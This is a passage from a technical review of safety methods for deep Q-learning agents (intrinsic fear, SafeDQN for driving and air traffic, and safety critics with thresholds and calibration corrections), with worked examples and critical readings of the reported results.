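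"Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear" proves that if the best policy is in a danger zone at most a fraction ε of the time, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the modified target lowers the average reward per step by at most λε, where λ is the weight on the danger penalty. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.02 per step. The bound is much weaker for a task whose only good route runs close to a hazard, because ε is larger.

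The fear model tends to overestimate the probability of danger, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer and half from a buffer of safe states. If only 1% of states are dangerous, this sampling raises the odds of danger 99-fold, and the model would learn a value of about 84% for a state with a true risk of 5%. The resulting false alarms matter less here than with a fixed threshold, because λ scales the penalty and the agent can still choose a state with a high F if the reward is large enough.

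Lipton and colleagues tested the method on two simple control problems and several Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. On a toy problem, the agents learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely, while a plain DQN kept returning to it. In Asteroids, they earned more reward and lost fewer lives. The improvement depended on the fear radius. When it was too small, the model predicted danger only once a catastrophe was unavoidable, and the penalty didn't seem to help.

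### Separate estimates of risk and reward for driving

The SafeDQN of Schmidt and colleagues trains one Q-network on reward and another, Q_C, on constraint cost, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It takes the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_C(s,a).$$

The paper has a plus sign here, but its formula for a penalised reward has a minus, and with positive costs and a positive λ, a plus sign would favour dangerous actions. Keeping the estimates separate helps when λ changes, because SafeDQN only has to weight its two estimates differently, whereas a single network trained on the combined reward has to relearn all its values.

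The algorithm adjusts λ every 2,000 steps by adding the recent collision rate minus a target of 0.001. Schmidt and colleagues present this as a trade-off that needs no manual tuning, but λ starts at 100 and can hardly fall. Training lasts two million steps, which allows 1,000 adjustments. Even with no collisions, each would lower λ by only 0.001, leaving it at 99. The designer's starting value therefore acts as a minimum.

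The learning targets are

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad y_C = c + \gamma \min_{a'} Q_C(s',a').$$

The reward target uses the value of the most rewarding next action, while the risk target uses the risk of the safest one, which may be a different action. Suppose a road leads to a junction where a fast move is worth 10 but has a 20% risk of collision, and a slow move is worth 4 with no risk. Without discounting, the road gets a value of 10 and a risk of zero, although no single move at the junction offers both. The vehicle therefore chooses the road over a safe detour worth 6. With λ = 100, it then takes the slow move and gets 4. With λ = 25, it takes the fast move, since 10 − 25 × 0.2 = 5 is more than 4, and accepts a collision risk that the road's risk estimate did not include.

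Schmidt and colleagues also tried a version in which both targets use the action with the best combined value, which removes this mismatch. It oscillated less during training and raised the return on a roundabout from 44 to 97. But its collision rate on one motorway task was 38%, compared with 18% for the standard version.

### Driving results

The test used six traffic scenarios, with four training runs for each method. The baselines were a plain DQN, PPO, and RCPO+, which is a Lagrangian version of PPO with a separate risk estimate. All of them received a penalty of 100 for a collision. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision.

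| Scenario | SafeDQN | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Right turn | 0 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Roundabout | 0 | 4 | 18 | 6 |
| Motorway merge | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Motorway split | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Motorway driving | 18 | 20 | 20 | 16 |

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that SafeDQN was much safer than all the baselines in five of the six scenarios. They base this on the figures in the table and on collision counts over all of training. In the table, SafeDQN is the only method without collisions in two scenarios and ties with at least one other method in three.

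The figures also make every method look better than it is, because Schmidt and colleagues first discarded all but the tenth of policies with the lowest collision rates in each run. Even 400 episodes without a collision would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.75%, while the target was 0.1%.

Safe agents didn't always drive well. SafeDQN's return in the merge scenario was only 5. Reaching the goal earns 100 and failing by a collision or a wrong turn loses 100, so the agent completed the merge in at most about half of the episodes. In the motorway driving scenario, SafeDQN was slow to find a safe policy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that random behaviour works fairly well there, which helps PPO because its policy starts out random, whereas a DQN has to find a good deterministic policy.

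They also measured the accuracy of the risk estimates by flagging every action whose estimated risk was above a threshold. *Recall* is the share of actions followed immediately by a collision that were flagged. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that were followed immediately by a collision. In motorway driving, recall was 0.86 and precision was 0.21, so for every 100 actions followed immediately by a collision, 86 were flagged, along with about 324 actions that were not followed immediately by one. In the other five scenarios, recall was between 0.81 and 0.96 and precision between 0.88 and 0.98.

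Some of the 324 false alarms may have been correct warnings, because an action that makes a collision unavoidable three steps later still counts as one. Good recall on immediate collisions is also weak evidence that the network detects dangers further ahead. A collision ends the episode, so its risk target is 1 and doesn't depend on the minimum in the formula. For more distant dangers, the minimum can make the estimate too low.

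### Missed dangers and false alarms

When a critic blocks actions whose estimated danger exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold blocks fewer safe actions but allows more dangerous ones. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. The critic's estimates average 0.1 for the safe actions, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 for the dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both sets of estimates are normally distributed, the results are as follows.

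| Threshold | Dangerous actions missed (of 20) | Safe actions blocked (of 980) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 490 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 156 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 22 | 43% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | Almost 100% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a danger is 100 times as bad as blocking a safe action, 0.2 is the best of the four thresholds. If it is 1,000 times as bad, 0.1 is the best, although it blocks half of the safe actions. High precision is therefore a poor goal when accidents are serious.

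The table understates the harm from missed dangers because the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value rather than a random one, and that action may well be a dangerous shortcut. Gao and colleagues warn of the same problem.

A threshold on discounted cost also treats different dangers alike. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limited the estimated future cost to 0.1 in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*. With γ = 0.99, a 10% risk of an immediate collision has a cost of 0.1, and so does a certain collision about 229 steps away, even though the vehicle still has time to avoid the distant one.

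One of the methods they tested, Recovery RL, switches to a backup policy whenever the critic's estimate exceeds the limit. Compared with an unconstrained agent, it reduced the share of unsafe steps from 12.6% to 0.7% when a robot arm pushed a cube, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% in simulated driving. Zhang and colleagues identify errors in the critic as the main weakness. The experiments used continuous actions and did not include a DQN, but the same kind of error would affect a threshold applied to a Q-network's estimates.

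### A threshold that moves with the situation

In *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, Wang and colleagues train SafeDQN to steer one aircraft to a target past others on fixed routes, choosing from nine combinations of speed and heading. A goal network learns from a reward of 1 for arriving and a tiny penalty for each step. A safety network learns from a penalty of 1 for a collision and 0.5 for coming too close to another aircraft. The agent drops every action whose safety value is below the average of the nine, rather than below a fixed threshold. It then takes the remaining action with the highest sum of goal and safety values.

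This rule always leaves at least one action, but it measures safety only relative to the alternatives. Suppose one action has a safety value of 0 and the other eight have −0.01, so all nine are almost perfectly safe. The average is about −0.009, and the rule drops eight of them. Now suppose four actions have a value of 0, four have −1 and one has −0.4. The average is −0.49, so the action at −0.4 passes even though four safer ones are available. The agent takes it if its goal value exceeds theirs by more than 0.4.

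Wang and colleagues tested the trained agents on 500 cases with ten routes. "Nearby traffic" means the agent saw only the three nearest aircraft and had trained with varying numbers of routes.

| Agent | Collisions | Out of time | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 15.0% | 0.0% | 203 |
| DQN, nearby traffic | 11.8% | 0.0% | 217 |
| SafeDQN | 11.8% | 3.8% | 325 |
| SafeDQN, nearby traffic | 2.0% | 1.8% | 316 |

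The safety network and the change in traffic information each lowered the collision rate from 15.0% to 11.8% on their own, and together they lowered it to 2.0%. A safety critic can therefore depend heavily on its inputs, and the drop to 2.0% can't be credited to the critic alone.

SafeDQN with nearby traffic arrived in 96.2% of cases, compared with 88.2% for the corresponding DQN, but needed 46% more steps. Wang and colleagues consider the extra steps worthwhile given the damage a collision would cause. Some of them probably come from the rule itself, which removes actions even in clear airspace. The agent also still explored randomly over all actions during training, so the 2.0% figure applies only to the trained agent.

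### Correcting a miscalibrated critic

Research from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on critics whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. The driving SafeDQN uses the lowest risk estimate across actions in its risk target, so it is prone to the underestimation that Gao and colleagues found. If each of its eight actions has a true risk of 0.10 and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest estimate averages about 0.03.

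The driving SafeDQN reduces this effect by adding up eight steps of recorded costs before it takes the minimum, but those steps can include random moves. If each move has a 5% chance of being random, there is a 30% chance that at least one of the seven moves after the first is random. A collision caused by such a move raises the estimated risk of the earlier action, even if that action was safe, so the design can overestimate risk as well as underestimate it.

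The proposed corrections therefore push cost estimates in opposite directions. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the estimated cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. *Safety Modulation* (2025) adds a training term that discourages large cost estimates, to keep the critic from overestimating future risk. A designer has to know whether a critic overestimates or underestimates cost before choosing between them, since the wrong correction would make the error worse.

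*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several critics and adds a multiple of the standard deviation of their estimates to the average. If five critics estimate 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.07. With a multiple of 1, the cautious estimate is 0.32, so a threshold of 0.3 blocks an action that the average would have allowed. The paper acknowledges that this leaves fewer policies to choose from.

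It also explains why errors in a cost critic matter more than errors in a reward critic. Reward estimates only have to rank the actions correctly, but a fixed limit on cost requires the estimates themselves to be accurate. In the earlier table, if a critic estimated every risk 0.1 too low, a threshold of 0.3 would act like one of 0.4, and the number of missed dangers would rise from 3.2 to 6.2. The same error would change nothing in the air-traffic rule, where the average shifts with the estimates, or in the driving rule, where every action's penalty falls equally. Both rules are still vulnerable to errors that differ between actions.

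Kandel and Moura start with a wide safety margin and narrow it as the critic improves. They allow an action only if its estimated future violation is zero. They also move the constraint boundary inwards by an amount based on the critic's recent errors, so the agent can learn from artificial violations before it commits real ones. One term in the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so 100 times as much data reduces it to a tenth.

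Their critic also assumes that the agent will take the safest next action, but here the assumption fits the agent's behaviour. With exact estimates and no randomness, an action with zero future violation always leads to a state with another such action, and the agent may choose only from those. They concede that their theoretical guarantees don't carry over exactly, because the errors they can measure aren't the critic's true errors. The first episode uses ordinary random exploration, before this protection exists.

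### How these networks compare with SDQN

SDQN needs a feasible starting policy, but these penalty and critic methods do not, so they are easier to use when no safe controller exists. Each still needs well-chosen numbers, such as Safe DQN's starting penalty and floor, the driving agent's initial λ, or the size of the air-traffic penalties. A designer who already has a tested controller gains little from this flexibility, because none of the three methods has a rule for staying close to that controller.

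During training, SDQN limits how far each new policy may depart from the reference policy, but no theorem covers its network estimates. Safe DQN's theorems describe the best policy for a fixed λ, not the policies the agent follows while it learns. The driving and air-traffic versions have no safety guarantee for training. The driving agent starts with 50,000 random steps and continues to make 5% of its moves at random.

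Those random moves affect which errors persist. SDQN can stop trying an action after a false alarm, so its lasting errors are mostly overestimates of danger. With eight actions and 5% random moves, the driving agent tries each action at least 0.6% of the time, so it keeps collecting data that can correct a false alarm. Its more worrying error is missing a danger several steps ahead because the minimum in its target hides it. The air-traffic rule tends to forbid harmless actions in clear airspace and can allow risky ones when several alternatives are worse. While λ is high, Safe DQN avoids risks that an average budget would allow, but once λ has fallen too far, it can go over budget permanently.
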